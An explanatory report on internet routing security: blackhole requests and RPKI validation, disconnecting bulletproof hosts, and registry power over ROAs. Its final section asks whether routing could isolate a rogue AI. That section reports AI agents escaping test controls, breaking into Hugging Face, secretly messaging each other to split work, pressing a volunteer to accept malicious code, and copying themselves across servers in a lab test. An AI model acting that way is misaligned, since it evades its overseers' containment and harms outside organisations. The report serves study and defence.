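*A Profile for Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) Discard Origin Authorizations (DOA)* (Snijders and Herdes, 2026) describes the choice this leaves for a provider that rejects invalid routes. It can exempt tagged routes from the check, which gives up the protection, or it can require customers to sign ROAs with a maxLength long enough to cover single addresses. Those ROAs make it easier to forge more-specific routes to the customers' addresses, as the attacker did with Hetzner's. A network of Cloudflare's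 size would need thousands of ROAs to cover each address separately, and new ROAs spread too slowly to help if they are signed during an attack.

Most big providers exempt the requests and check them only against routing registries, according to Herdes. *RTBH and RPKI* (Bensley, 2026) explains how this works at providers including Inter.link, Bensley's employer. The provider takes each prefix registered for a customer, such as a /24, and accepts tagged routes to any single address inside it. It does the same for the customer's customers, and their customers in turn, as listed in the AS-SET. The holders of those addresses have not agreed to this, and anyone can add another network to their own AS-SET. A customer whose AS-SET includes Cloudflare, directly or through another network's AS-SET, could therefore blackhole a Cloudflare address.

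Herdes showed a real example in his talk *False immunity*. The network AS55720 sent a blackhole request for a Cloudflare address it had no right to, and a top-tier carrier accepted the request based on registry data. Cloudflare had signed a Route Origin Authorization (ROA) for the block that contained the address, but the carrier did not check it.

### How carriers treat very long prefixes

Some carriers also skip origin validation for very long prefixes that carry no blackhole tag. Lumen did this when it accepted the false 1.1.1.1/32 that came through Telecom Egypt, and its customers could not reach 1.1.1.1, although neighbouring addresses such as 1.1.1.2 still worked. According to a network engineer's account of Herdes's talk, Lumen told Cloudflare that the exemption was deliberate. It let customers with several links choose which link carried traffic for a single address, a service some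 customers pay for.

In Herdes's test of 15 large carriers, only Lumen and Zayo accepted invalid routes to single addresses, while PCCW and 12 others rejected them. PCCW's result is encouraging, but the test routes carried no blackhole tag, so it doesn't show how the company would treat a false blackhole request. A carrier can reject an invalid route but accept it with the tag, since it may apply a separate policy to tagged routes. To find out, a researcher could send each carrier false blackhole requests for an unused address. The results would also depend on the sender's relationship with the carrier, because many providers accept these requests only from customers.

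### Attack defences used for a national block

Indian providers probably used their blackholing systems to enforce the June 2026 block of Telegram. Bhatia tested router configurations in a laboratory to find out why Tata Teleservices and Lightstorm were originating Telegram's IPv6 prefixes. He concluded that the companies had very likely treated those prefixes as they would treat their own during an attack.

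An ordinary null route would have blocked Telegram without changing what the providers announced. Their customers' routers would still have received routes with Telegram as the origin, and only a trace of the packets would have revealed that the provider was dropping them. A blackholing system, however, is designed to announce the block to neighbouring networks, so the providers' own AS numbers appeared as the origin. Bhatia was "quite sure" of this explanation, but a laboratory test can show only that such a configuration produces the observed routes. Confirming that the providers used one would require seeing their configurations.

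The false origin also put Lightstorm's customers in Nepal at risk because it gave Lightstorm's route a short AS path. A Nepalese network that also bought transit from another provider would usually have preferred Lightstorm's route and sent its users' Telegram traffic to be discarded. If Lightstorm had announced a more-specific prefix, it would have attracted the traffic even from networks that preferred the other provider.

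Origin checks might not have protected the Nepalese network. Telegram's ROAs could make Lightstorm's route invalid, but networks that accept blackhole requests usually exempt routes tagged for blackholing from these checks. A provider that enforces a government order with blackhole requests, which are meant to defend against attacks, may therefore also bypass the check that limited Rcom's leak.

### Proposed repairs

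Bertenbreiter (2026) asked the RIPE routing working group on 8 August how operators reconciled blackhole requests with ROAs, and the discussion lasted until early September. Håvard Eidnes wondered why there was a problem, since requests normally travel only from a customer to its direct provider, which can write an exception for that customer's addresses. Job Snijders recommended a version of this that providers can use now. For each direct customer, the provider builds a list of the prefixes that the customer itself originates with authorisation from a ROA. The provider accepts tagged /32s only inside those prefixes and refreshes the list every few hours.

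This would have stopped Eletronet's request, because no ROA authorised Eletronet to originate Cloudflare's addresses. But the provider has to automate the updates, and it can't serve its customers' customers this way. Snijders still thought it much safer than accepting any route with the right tag, which he compared to using "welcome01" as a default password.

A looser form of origin validation would require less work. The router would ignore maxLength for tagged routes but still check that the origin matched the ROA. The German exchange operator DE-CIX already does this on its route servers, the machines that pass routes among an exchange's members. Herdes favoured this approach on the NANOG list in July. However, an operator may mistakenly apply the exception to ordinary routes and lose the protection of maxLength altogether. Snijders also objected that address holders had set the limit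 intending providers to respect it. He suggested ignoring it only when the request came directly from the AS named in the ROA. Herdes liked this safeguard but asked what providers should do about requests that had passed through another network.

A third approach uses the covering route, the next less-specific route that contains the address. The provider would accept a request only if it already sent traffic for that larger block to the neighbour making the request, so it would matter little which end of the link dropped the traffic. Any checks the provider had applied to the covering route would also apply indirectly to the request. Snijders considered this the better approach operationally, but said that today's commercial routers could not easily make the comparison. A backup provider that normally reached the customer through another network could also refuse a genuine request.

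The most ambitious proposal is a signed record called a discard origin authorisation (DOA). *Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) object profile for Discard Origin Authorizations (DOA)* (Snijders, Abrahamsson and Maddison, March 2022) first set it out, but the draft expired that September. Snijders and Herdes revived it in August 2026. The address holder uses a DOA to list the address blocks it covers, the AS that may request a discard, and the tags that count as a request. The record covers only single addresses unless the holder specifies other prefix lengths. The holder can also name neighbouring networks that may pass the request on.

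Under the draft, a router would check a discard request against DOAs before applying the usual origin check. If the request matched one, the router could install it even if the route was invalid under the holder's ROA. Any other tagged route would go through the normal checks, which could reject it for its length or origin.

The table compares how these checks would treat three tagged routes to 1.1.1.1/32, assuming Cloudflare's ROA has a maxLength of 24 unless stated otherwise.

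| Check | Genuine request from Cloudflare | False request that names the hijacker as origin | False request that names Cloudflare as origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lists only | Accepted | Accepted if the hijacker's AS-SET includes Cloudflare | Accepted if the hijacker's AS-SET includes Cloudflare |
| Ordinary ROV | Rejected as too long | Rejected | Rejected as too long |
| ROV with a maxLength of 32 | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted unless a path check detects the forgery |
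| ROV that ignores maxLength for tagged routes | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted unless requests must come directly from the origin |
| DOA, then ordinary ROV | Accepted if Cloudflare has signed a DOA | Rejected | Rejected unless the hijacker is an authorised neighbour or hides its own AS number |
| Match with the covering route | Accepted if the provider uses the same neighbour to reach Cloudflare | Rejected if the provider reaches Cloudflare another way | Rejected if the provider reaches Cloudflare another way |

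### A longer maxLength or a new record?

The working group mainly disagreed about whether operators needed DOAs at all. Bensley proposed that holders raise maxLength to 32, and that providers accept the longer routes only with the blackhole tag and use ASPA and RFC 9234 to check the path. He argued that a short maxLength cannot prove who really announced a route, and compared relying on it to using longer passwords instead of adding a second form of identification. Providers were already accepting requests for single addresses without the holders' consent. If they checked ROAs instead, holders who didn't want the service could opt out by keeping a short maxLength.

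Other participants objected that a longer maxLength would also authorise routes unrelated to blackholing. Antonis Chariton warned that a hijacker who forged the origin could announce smaller blocks as valid routes, as an attacker did to Hetzner four days after Bensley made his proposal. Ben Cartwright-Cox pointed out that some providers accept /25s and smaller blocks within their own networks, where outsiders might never see a hijack. Gert Doering, one of the engineers who defined the blackhole tag, did not want to authorise /32s that he wasn't announcing, because anyone could forge them.

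Bensley is right that maxLength can't authenticate a route, but his proposal depends on other networks applying the path checks he recommends, which few do yet. A ROA also has no field that limits a long prefix to blackhole requests. Even if one provider accepted /32s only with the blackhole tag, other networks would still treat untagged routes of any length the ROA permits as valid.

Discussing the Hetzner hijack, Bensley said the main question was why the attacker's transit provider had accepted the route. He and Cartwright-Cox found that the registry lists of the networks involved did not include Hetzner, so a filter built from those lists should have blocked the route.

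Bensley also objected to DOAs. An attacker could forge a path that satisfied one, just as with a ROA. The list of networks allowed to pass a request on might conflict with the holder's ASPA record. And because a holder normally announces no /32 of its own, a false request that succeeded would have no legitimate /32 to compete with. Herdes answered that ASPA could apply to blackhole requests too, and that holders might reasonably want fewer networks to pass on a blackhole request than pass on an ordinary route. By then he had come to see a separate record as the only way for holders to state clearly which discards they permit.

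Nick Hilliard asked whether signed records, which take time to spread, were suitable for attacks that change quickly. Snijders replied that a holder would publish its DOA when it connected to a new provider, long before any attack. Deployment is a larger obstacle, because address registries, validation software and router makers would all have to support the new record, and holders would have to repeat much of the work they had done for ROAs. The August draft still had no text in its sections on security and day-to-day operation.

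In July, Herdes advised against pressing more networks to accept blackhole requests until the industry had solved the validation problem. Each network that accepts them without checking the origin gives hijackers another place to send false ones.

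## What else gets cut off when a hostile network is disconnected?

A blackhole request cuts off a single address, so it does little against a "bulletproof host", a company that rents thousands of addresses to criminals. These hosts ignore complaints and often move customers to new addresses. Other networks have therefore acted against whole hosts by refusing to carry their traffic or by blocking every prefix on a shared list. An address registry could in principle go further and withdraw the signed records used to verify a host's routes. All these measures also affect anyone else using the same network or addresses.

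### McColo loses its transit

McColo rented out servers in San Jose, California. Its customers hosted child sexual abuse images, fake pharmacies and the controllers of several botnets, which are groups of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Complaints had achieved little, according to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009). Brian Krebs, a Washington Post reporter, spent four months gathering evidence from security companies and showed it to McColo's two transit providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Both dropped McColo, and its servers went offline on 11 November 2008. PCCW had used the same power against Pakistan Telecom's prefixes nine months earlier, but only to stop a mistake.

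Six major botnets lost contact with their controllers, and spam fell at once. *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo* (Claburn, 2008) reports one count that fell from 30.1 messages a second to 11.9, a drop of 60%. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation that lists abusive networks, also puts the fall in delivery attempts at about 60% in *Another one bytes the dust*. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low ones came from mail providers that counted only the spam left after blocklists had rejected most botnet mail.

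The effect was temporary. On 15 November a reseller connected McColo to the carrier Telia, which cancelled the route within hours. In those hours the infected computers started sending spam again, because the disconnection had not cleaned them. Some of the control servers had already moved once, from the American host Atrivo, which went offline weeks before McColo. Some were now moving to Russia. According to Google (2009), spam was back at its old volume by the second half of March 2009, about four months after the cut. Computerworld's *Spam recovers from knockout blow* reports that spammers seemed to be building sturdier botnets and avoiding hosts as conspicuous as McColo.

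No one appears to have counted McColo's honest customers. Kuenzler (2008), in *McColo*, quoted a routing report to the NANOG list on 16 November that showed no other networks behind McColo, so the second cut probably didn't take any separate provider offline. But networks that had depended on McColo before 11 November could have left by then, and the report doesn't show who rented individual servers. Clayton's data weakly suggest that little legitimate email came from McColo. At a British provider with about 150,000 customers, ordinary email stayed fairly steady at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, while rejected messages to non-existent addresses fell from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000.

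Spamhaus assumed that disconnecting McColo had also set back any police investigations into its customers, since the servers that investigators might have been watching went offline or moved abroad.

### Bitcanal and the networks behind it

Bitcanal, a Portuguese hosting company, hijacked address blocks that their holders were not using and apparently leased them to spammers, who benefited from the addresses' clean reputation. Some of its hijacks affected active organisations, including the Texas attorney general's office. On 25 June 2018 the researcher Ronald Guilmette described its latest hijacks to the NANOG list and asked why Bitcanal's transit providers still carried them.

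Bitcanal lost its connections one at a time over the next 15 days. APNIC's *Shutting down the BGP Hijack Factory* (2018), by Doug Madory, records that the carriers GTT and Cogent dropped it immediately. It then reconnected through the Belgian carrier BICS, which dropped it after learning of its reputation. It also lost its ports at Internet exchanges in London and Amsterdam, through which it had sent hijacked routes directly to other networks. Hurricane Electric stopped peering with it on 9 July, and its last transit provider, the Portuguese company IP Telecom, cut it off on 10 July.

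This was slow because each company decided separately. The German exchange DE-CIX had reportedly expelled Bitcanal a year earlier, and Madory asks whether other exchanges would have acted sooner if they had known. Several exchanges contacted in 2018 had kept no routing records to check the accusations against.

Other networks lost service along with Bitcanal. Routed Solutions, nominally a customer, went offline when Bitcanal lost its transit, then returned through the provider M247. It may not have been an innocent customer, because its registration listed Bitcanal as its administrative contact. Three address blocks registered to holders in Poland and Lithuania moved from Bitcanal to the host Meerfarbig, which disconnected them once it learned where they had come from. Madory gives no other reason. If the holders had done nothing wrong, they lost service twice because of their former provider.

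Bitcanal's owner, João Silveira, told the news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that one or two customers might have injected the false routes. His account is hard to believe after years of documented hijacks. The disconnection helped the rightful holders of the addresses by ending Bitcanal's own announcements, but its effect on spam is unclear. Some of the site's readers noticed less junk mail, but one wrote that it had returned within a day and a half.

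### Sanctioned hosts that change their numbers

Stark Industries, a hosting company that appeared two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, became a major source of cyberattacks on European targets. On 20 May 2025 the EU sanctioned the company and the Moldovan brothers behind it, Ivan and Yuri Neculiti. Moldovan and EU media had reported the planned sanctions 12 days earlier.

Stark had prepared for the sanctions. *One Step Ahead*, by the security company Recorded Future, dates the first transfers of Stark's Russian infrastructure to 10 April. According to GreyNoise's *Stark Industries Shell Game*, the RIPE registry listed Stark's network AS44477 under a new organisation by the day of the sanctions. On 24 June a new network, AS209847, appeared under the Dutch company WorkTitans and the brand the.hosting. Recorded Future could still attribute most of the infrastructure to Stark.

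The sanctions also did not cover MIRhosting, a Dutch provider that had been one of Stark's two main links to the Internet and became WorkTitans' only one. According to the newspaper de Volkskrant, cited by KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the two companies' networks were the most used in pro-Russian attacks on Danish government bodies in November 2025. MIRhosting said it had seen no unusual traffic at the time.

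On 18 May 2026, Dutch investigators arrested two men linked to the companies on charges of breaking sanctions law and seized more than 800 servers. MIRhosting paused its service to WorkTitans, and the.hosting told customers that the data on their servers was permanently lost. MIRhosting's founder, Andrey Nesterenko, who was one of the men arrested, denied evading sanctions and said that closing his company would "harm many people who have done nothing wrong". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the 800 rented servers could easily have included some used by honest customers. Losing transit would have harmed those customers less, because a disconnected server keeps its files.

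Another bulletproof host, Aeza Group, changed AS numbers after the United States imposed sanctions on it. On 20 July 2025, the security company Silent Push saw address ranges from Aeza's AS210644 begin moving to AS211522, which belonged to the company Hypercore. A network that had blocked only the old AS number, and not the prefixes themselves, would have let those addresses back in. Hosts can also replace their prefixes, but this costs more. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) concludes that pressure on the established hosts has split the market among newcomers without reducing demand.

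### Shared lists of networks to drop

Spamhaus publishes Don't Route Or Peer (DROP), a list of prefixes, and a companion list of AS numbers. A Spamhaus investigator confirms serious abuse before adding a prefix. Anyone can download DROP for free, and a network that uses it can discard traffic to and from the listed addresses or refuse routes to them. A private organisation's decision therefore takes effect in any country where a network uses the list, even if no government there has ordered a block.

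*Stop, DROP, and ROA* (Oliver, Akiwate and colleagues, 2022) tracked 712 prefixes that Spamhaus added to its DROP list between June 2019 and March 2022. Within 30 days of being listed, 19% had disappeared from public routing data. The share was 71% for hijacked prefixes and 55% for those that no registry had allocated, but much lower for bulletproof hosts. Hosts that legitimately hold their addresses have more to lose by giving them up than hijackers, who can steal another block. The researchers could not prove that the listings caused the withdrawals.

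Few carriers seem to use DROP to filter routes. Oliver and colleagues found only three networks feeding the RouteViews collectors that appeared to do so, and one confirmed it. The total number of networks using DROP must be higher, because a network can also discard the packets at a firewall, which doesn't show up in the collectors' data. For the same reason, outsiders can't easily tell which users have lost access to a listed address.

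A prefix's holder must prove to Spamhaus that the problem is over and will not recur before Spamhaus will remove the prefix from its list. The addresses often seem to change hands first. Among the removed prefixes that gained a ROA during the study, 82% of the ROAs named a different AS from the one using the prefix when Spamhaus listed it. Registries had also taken back 17% of the listed bulletproof-hosting prefixes by the end of the study.

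A listing covers every address in the prefix, including those used by honest customers of a bulletproof host. It can also remain after the abuse ends. The rightful holder of a hijacked block may have to get Spamhaus to remove the listing before using the block, and someone who leases a block can inherit a previous tenant's listing. A website linked to Silveira that leased out addresses devoted much of its customer advice to this problem.

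Blocklists alone did not stop Bitcanal. Fawcett (2018), in *Shutting down the BGP Hijack Factory*, counts 103 related Spamhaus listings, the earliest from 2014, which eventually covered nearly all of Bitcanal's addresses. Bitcanal still kept its transit for four years. But a listing can give other companies grounds to act. Guilmette (2018), in *AS3266*, credits pressure from Spamhaus with persuading one exchange to act against Bitcanal the year before its providers did.

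### What a registry could do to a ROA

Transit providers and users of DROP decide only what their own networks carry. A registry could affect many networks at once, because most large carriers now use the RPKI to reject false routes. *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (Cooper, Heilman and colleagues, 2013) examines what would happen if a registry were hacked or compelled by a government to misuse its position.

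RPKI certificates form a hierarchy that follows the allocation of addresses. A provider with a certificate from a registry can certify the address space it has passed to customers. An issuer can revoke a certificate it issued, which invalidates everything beneath it. It can also delete the certificate or replace it with one that covers fewer addresses. Unlike revoking a certificate, deleting or replacing it adds nothing to the public list of revoked certificates.

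Replacing the certificate allows a very precise attack. In the researchers' example, the American carrier Sprint has certified addresses for a customer, Continental Broadband, which has signed five ROAs. Sprint wants to disable only the one for 63.174.16.0/20. Revoking the customer's certificate would invalidate all five, so Sprint instead issues a new certificate that omits the 256 addresses beginning with 63.174.24. The ROA for the /20 now includes addresses that its signer no longer holds, so networks checking the signatures discard it. The other four ROAs don't include any of the omitted addresses, so they remain valid.

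This power crosses borders because registries and large providers serve many countries. RIPE NCC is subject to Dutch law, but Cooper and colleagues found that it could disable ROAs in Asia and the Americas. The North American registry, ARIN, could disable ROAs in Europe and the Middle East through the blocks it has certified for Sprint. A network that loses its ROA this way may have no remedy in its own courts.

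### The Dutch police order of 2011

Police have already tried to use a registry against criminals, though not to change routing. The DNSChanger malware made infected computers send their lookups to rogue name servers, which redirected searches to earn the criminals advertising money. Shutting down the servers would have left about four million people unable to look up websites. Instead, the non-profit ISC temporarily ran honest name servers at the same addresses, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge University's security researchers. The authorities wanted the registry to lock the registrations so that no one could take over the addresses.

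On 8 November 2011, Dutch police ordered RIPE NCC to lock the registrations of four address blocks until 22 March 2012, and RIPE NCC complied. According to a participant in the NANOG mailing list's *DNS Changer items* thread, a US federal court had ordered the lock and American officials had asked the Netherlands for help.

The order's legal basis was weak. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, noted that the order relied on a general provision about the duties of the police, although more specific provisions on criminal procedure seemed to apply. In *NCC acting on registrations pursuant to "police order"?*, Luck (2011) objected that RIPE NCC had recently promised not to alter registrations, and by extension certificates and ROAs, without a Dutch court order. RIPE NCC's director, Axel Pawlik, answered that its lawyers had warned it could be liable if it refused.

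RIPE NCC then received independent legal advice that there were insufficient grounds for the order, and it unlocked the blocks on 10 January 2012, ten weeks early. The lock had lasted two months and never affected whether anyone could reach the addresses. RIPE NCC also summoned the Dutch state to court. By August it had reallocated two of the four blocks, which surprised people who had worked on the clean-up, according to Senki's *RIPE NCC Responds to the Rove Digital/DNS Changer Re-allocations*.

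RIPE NCC's rules are now stricter. Under its *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations from Law Enforcement Authorities* (2026), RIPE NCC changes a registration only in response to an order that is binding under Dutch law or meets the EU's regulation on electronic evidence. Authorities outside the EU, and EU authorities whose requests fall outside that regulation, must go through mutual legal assistance treaties. RIPE NCC promises to challenge orders it considers illegal and, where the law allows, to tell the members concerned. The policy does not mention ROAs, but it applies to requests for any "specific action".

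RIPE NCC (2026) freezes the registration of a sanctioned holder's IP addresses but not their use. The holder can't transfer the addresses or obtain more, but its routes keep working. This helps explain why the leaked plan was so useful to Stark, which could still transfer its AS number before the freeze.

### Would losing a ROA disconnect a network?

Defenders of the RPKI can point out that a registry only publishes records and that each network decides which routes to use. If a ROA disappears, its holder's route normally becomes "not found", which networks accept, but the result depends on what other ROAs cover the same addresses.

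A registry could also sign a ROA for AS0, a reserved number that no network may use as an origin, to indicate that nobody should announce the prefix. The table shows the validation results for the main cases.

| What happens to the records | State of the holder's route | At networks that reject invalid routes |
|---|---|---|
| The holder's ROA disappears and no other ROA covers the prefix | Not found | Still accepted, but more exposed to hijackers |
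| The holder's ROA disappears and a ROA for a larger block names another AS | Invalid | Rejected |
| The registry adds an AS0 ROA and the holder's ROA remains | Valid | Still accepted, because one match is enough |
| The holder's ROA disappears and the registry adds an AS0 ROA | Invalid | Rejected |

The reply therefore fails when a larger block has its own ROA, which is common where a provider has passed part of its space to a customer, or when the registry adds a record. Registries have been cautious about AS0. Oliver and colleagues report that by May 2022 only APNIC and LACNIC signed such ROAs, and only for addresses they had not allocated. Both published them separately and advised operators not to reject routes automatically based on them. RIPE NCC withdrew a similar proposal. Critics feared it would lead to further measures, and thought registries without round-the-clock staff should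 not have so much control over routing.

The reply's other claim, that an invalid route may still work, was stronger in 2013. Cooper and colleagues described two policies that networks might adopt. A strict network would drop all invalid routes, while a lenient one would still use an invalid route if it had no valid route for the same prefix. The lenient policy protects against a misbehaving registry but not against a more-specific hijack like the one in 2008. Most of the largest carriers have since chosen the strict policy.

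Accidental errors don't always cut a network off. A faulty ROA disconnected North Korea, but most of the invalid prefixes in the study that CableLabs summarised could still be reached from every network tested. Many of these may have stayed reachable because a valid route to a larger block led to a network that could still deliver the traffic. An isolated host with no such route would probably lose contact with most of the Internet, though some networks would still reach it.

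Restoring the ROA might not reconnect the host immediately either. Some address holders publish their ROAs on a server at the same addresses the ROAs protect. Cooper and colleagues show that a network that has rejected the route to that server can't download the corrected record from it, so a brief error can cause an outage that lasts until an engineer intervenes. *From the Consent of the Routed*, a later paper by Heilman, Cooper and colleagues, proposed tools that would detect suspicious changes to RPKI records and make such takedowns harder to hide.

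### How the three measures compare

| | Withdrawing transit | Shared drop list | Changing RPKI records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes once a provider acts, but Bitcanal's providers and exchanges took 15 days | As fast as networks download the list, though many never do | Slower than BGP, after what may be weeks of legal procedure |
| Precision | Everything that depends on the connection, including customer networks | A prefix or a whole AS | Down to a /24, if the issuer replaces certificates carefully |
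| Reach beyond the ordering country | Worldwide if every provider leaves; otherwise the host stays connected | Any network that chooses to use the list | Every network that rejects invalid routes, if the change makes the route invalid |
| Ease of reversal | Easy if any provider agrees to reconnect the host | The holder must satisfy Spamhaus, and each network must update its copy | The issuer can restore the record, but the holder may need a foreign court to compel it |

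The measures also differ in how many parties have to agree. Bitcanal lost its connections only after about half a dozen providers, in several countries, had each looked at the evidence. That took years of complaints, but it meant that one bad decision could not have taken the company offline. For an order to a registry, only one court has to agree. Networks in countries where that court has no authority would then reject the route automatically, and most of their operators would not know about the order.

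## Could routing be used to cut off a rogue AI, and who else would lose service?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and users. If one were running on servers that those people did not control, network operators could try to cut it off, as they have cut off criminal hosts. The operators could isolate some of its servers within minutes, but those servers would keep running, and cutting the AI off worldwide would take many other people offline.

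In 2026, AI developers and a British government institute disclosed incidents in which AI agents broke into or tried to deceive outside organisations. None of the disclosures describes an agent that set up a copy of itself on an outside server and kept it running.

### What have AI agents done outside their test environments?

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls that kept them off the Internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they found ways to leave one another messages and divide up the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. The company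 called the incident a "warning shot".

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. A setup error had left the test machines online, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no Internet access. Anthropic says no model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

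The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents Internet access, so they did not escape. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, including an attempt to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, which the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI disclosed that two more models had escaped their tests.

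In the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI describe in detail, the models seem to have run only on computers that their developers or testers controlled, even while acting on other people's systems. The testers could therefore end the activity by stopping the tests, without help from a carrier or a foreign hosting company.

### Could an AI keep itself running on outside servers?

The best evidence comes from a laboratory test in which Palisade Research, an AI-safety group, told agents to break into computers and install working copies of an AI model there. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them to a powerful enough computer can run the model.

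Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes one run with Qwen3.6-27B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The model fits on a single high-end graphics processor. After one prompt, it spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next computer without human help. The researchers stopped the run after three stages, while the last copy was still working.

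That model succeeded in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it was installing copies of a Qwen model, not itself. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private. One of those models would have to obtain its own weights before it could install copies of itself.

The researchers had also deliberately made the target computers vulnerable. According to an earlier study cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an AI's autonomy, persistence and access to tools matter more than its ability to copy itself. In earlier tests, AISI found that models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. Palisade's results suggest that copying has become much easier, but they provide little evidence about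 keeping access because nobody was trying to remove the copies.

### Shutting down the whole Internet

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, told Vox that he studied the most drastic responses to a rogue AI because people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers nuclear explosions in space that would damage electronics, a shutdown of the global Internet, and specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer assumes an extreme case in which the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He includes only measures that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

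Vermeer describes two ways to use BGP for a shutdown. In the first, the largest carriers, which reach the whole Internet without buying transit, all withdraw their routes at once. He expects this to make nearly the entire Internet unreachable. However, the US government would need to control almost all these carriers at the same time, and Vermeer thinks most are probably based in other countries. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and might automatically reverse it.

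Some traffic would still get through even if these carriers withdrew completely. Networks that peer directly could still communicate, and so could two servers at the same hosting company. Vermeer accepts that a capable AI might find paths through smaller networks and private links.

The second method attacks the certificates behind BGPsec, the BGP extension that signs each step of an AS path. Anyone who controlled the authorities that issue certificates to the largest carriers could revoke those certificates, and networks that use BGPsec would then reject the carriers' announcements. But hardly any networks use BGPsec. Vermeer acknowledges this and cites a 2022 survey in which only 15% of respondents had even reviewed or tested it. The respondents belonged to a routing-security initiative, so the share among all networks was probably lower.

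Many networks do use the same certificates for route origin validation (ROV), which Vermeer does not discuss. But revoking a carrier's certificate would mostly leave its routes "not found" rather than "invalid". To cut the carrier off, the registry would also have to sign records that conflicted with the carrier's routes. Five separate registries would have to do this to reach every large carrier.

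Vermeer also considers attacking the Domain Name System's root servers, which may be easier because American organisations run nine of the 12 groups. An AI could get around such an attack by using IP addresses directly. Physical disconnection would be harder still, since the world has more than 1,000 Internet exchanges and about 600 active or planned undersea cables.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide. An Internet shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety and the control of power and water systems. It would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove every copy without using the Internet to coordinate. Vermeer overestimates what revoking certificates would do, but his conclusions about BGP still hold, because there is even less reason to rely on a method that is weaker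 than he assumed.

Vermeer's paper excludes local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, although he thinks they are likely to be critical to any overall strategy. His findings therefore don't settle whether networks could usefully cut off a known set of servers.

### Forty rented servers

Suppose a rogue AI runs on 40 rented servers, each in a different /24, at hosting companies in several countries, and investigators know all 40 addresses. A government orders its national carrier to announce a false route to each /24 and deliberately let the routes spread, which Pakistan Telecom did by mistake in 2008.

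Because most networks refuse prefixes longer than /24, the carrier has to take a block of 256 addresses for each of the 40 it is targeting, or 10,240 in all. The other 10,200 may belong to the hosting companies' honest customers, whose users around the world would also lose service. Some of those addresses may each serve many websites.

Most of the false routes would also fail to spread widely. About 67% of IPv4 prefixes worldwide have a valid ROA, so if the 40 blocks followed that pattern, 27 would have one. Validating networks would reject the false routes to those 27, although some of these networks would still lose traffic to the false routes because their providers don't check. The false routes to the 13 blocks without ROAs could spread almost everywhere if the hosting companies announced only larger blocks.

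The 13 servers without ROAs would probably lose most of their connections, along with up to 3,315 neighbouring addresses, while much of the Internet could still reach the other 27 servers. A single surviving copy might be enough for the AI to spread again.

The government could instead order providers inside the country to install null routes for the 40 exact addresses and keep them out of BGP announcements to other networks. This would spare the neighbours, as well as users abroad whose traffic doesn't cross the country.

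Suppose that 10 of the servers are in that country and 30 are abroad. Before the order, the 40 servers could form 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2). The null routes break the 300 pairs that link a server inside the country to one outside, and may also break some of the 45 pairs inside it. All 435 pairs among the foreign servers survive if their traffic doesn't pass through the country. The AI could no longer use its domestic servers together with the rest, but it could carry on with the other 30.

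As with a blackhole request, the foreign servers could still send packets into the country but would get no replies, so they could flood a target but not hold a normal connection with it.

The table compares these measures with others that networks have used against hostile servers.

| Measure against the 40 servers | Addresses it affects | Where it works | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| False routes to the /24s | 10,240 | Networks that accept the routes or send traffic through one that does | The announcing carrier, and neighbours that pass the routes on |
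| Null routes in one country | 40 | That country's networks | The country's providers |
| Blackhole requests | 40 | Providers that honour them | Each hosting company, or whoever else is responsible for the address |
| Withdrawal of transit | All the addresses of each hosting company | Worldwide, if every provider withdraws | All the companies' providers |
| Switching off the machines | 40 | Everywhere | Each hosting company |

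Even the precise measures can harm other people if the AI has hacked its servers instead of renting them, as in Palisade's test. A hacked server's address might also serve a shop or a hospital, whose users would lose access.

The list of 40 addresses is an optimistic assumption. In AISI's tests, an agent sent traffic through Tor, a network of relays that hides where traffic comes from, so its targets would have seen a relay's address rather than the agent's own. OpenAI's agents worked partly through services that many other people used. Blocking such a service's addresses would cut off all its users and might not affect the computers running the AI.

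### The same checks stop deliberate cuts

Origin checks would reject a false route to a rogue AI's server just as they would reject Pakistan Telecom's false route to YouTube. A network could not tell from either announcement whether it came from an engineer's mistake or an emergency order. As more networks adopt these checks, leaked blocks will do less harm, and governments will find it harder to use false routes to cut off a server worldwide.

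Networks could in theory accept an emergency authority's routes even when they conflicted with ROAs. That authority, or anyone who hacked it or put legal pressure on it, could then take almost any service offline. Governments that have ordered blocks of YouTube, Twitter and Telegram would also be unlikely to agree on who should run the authority.

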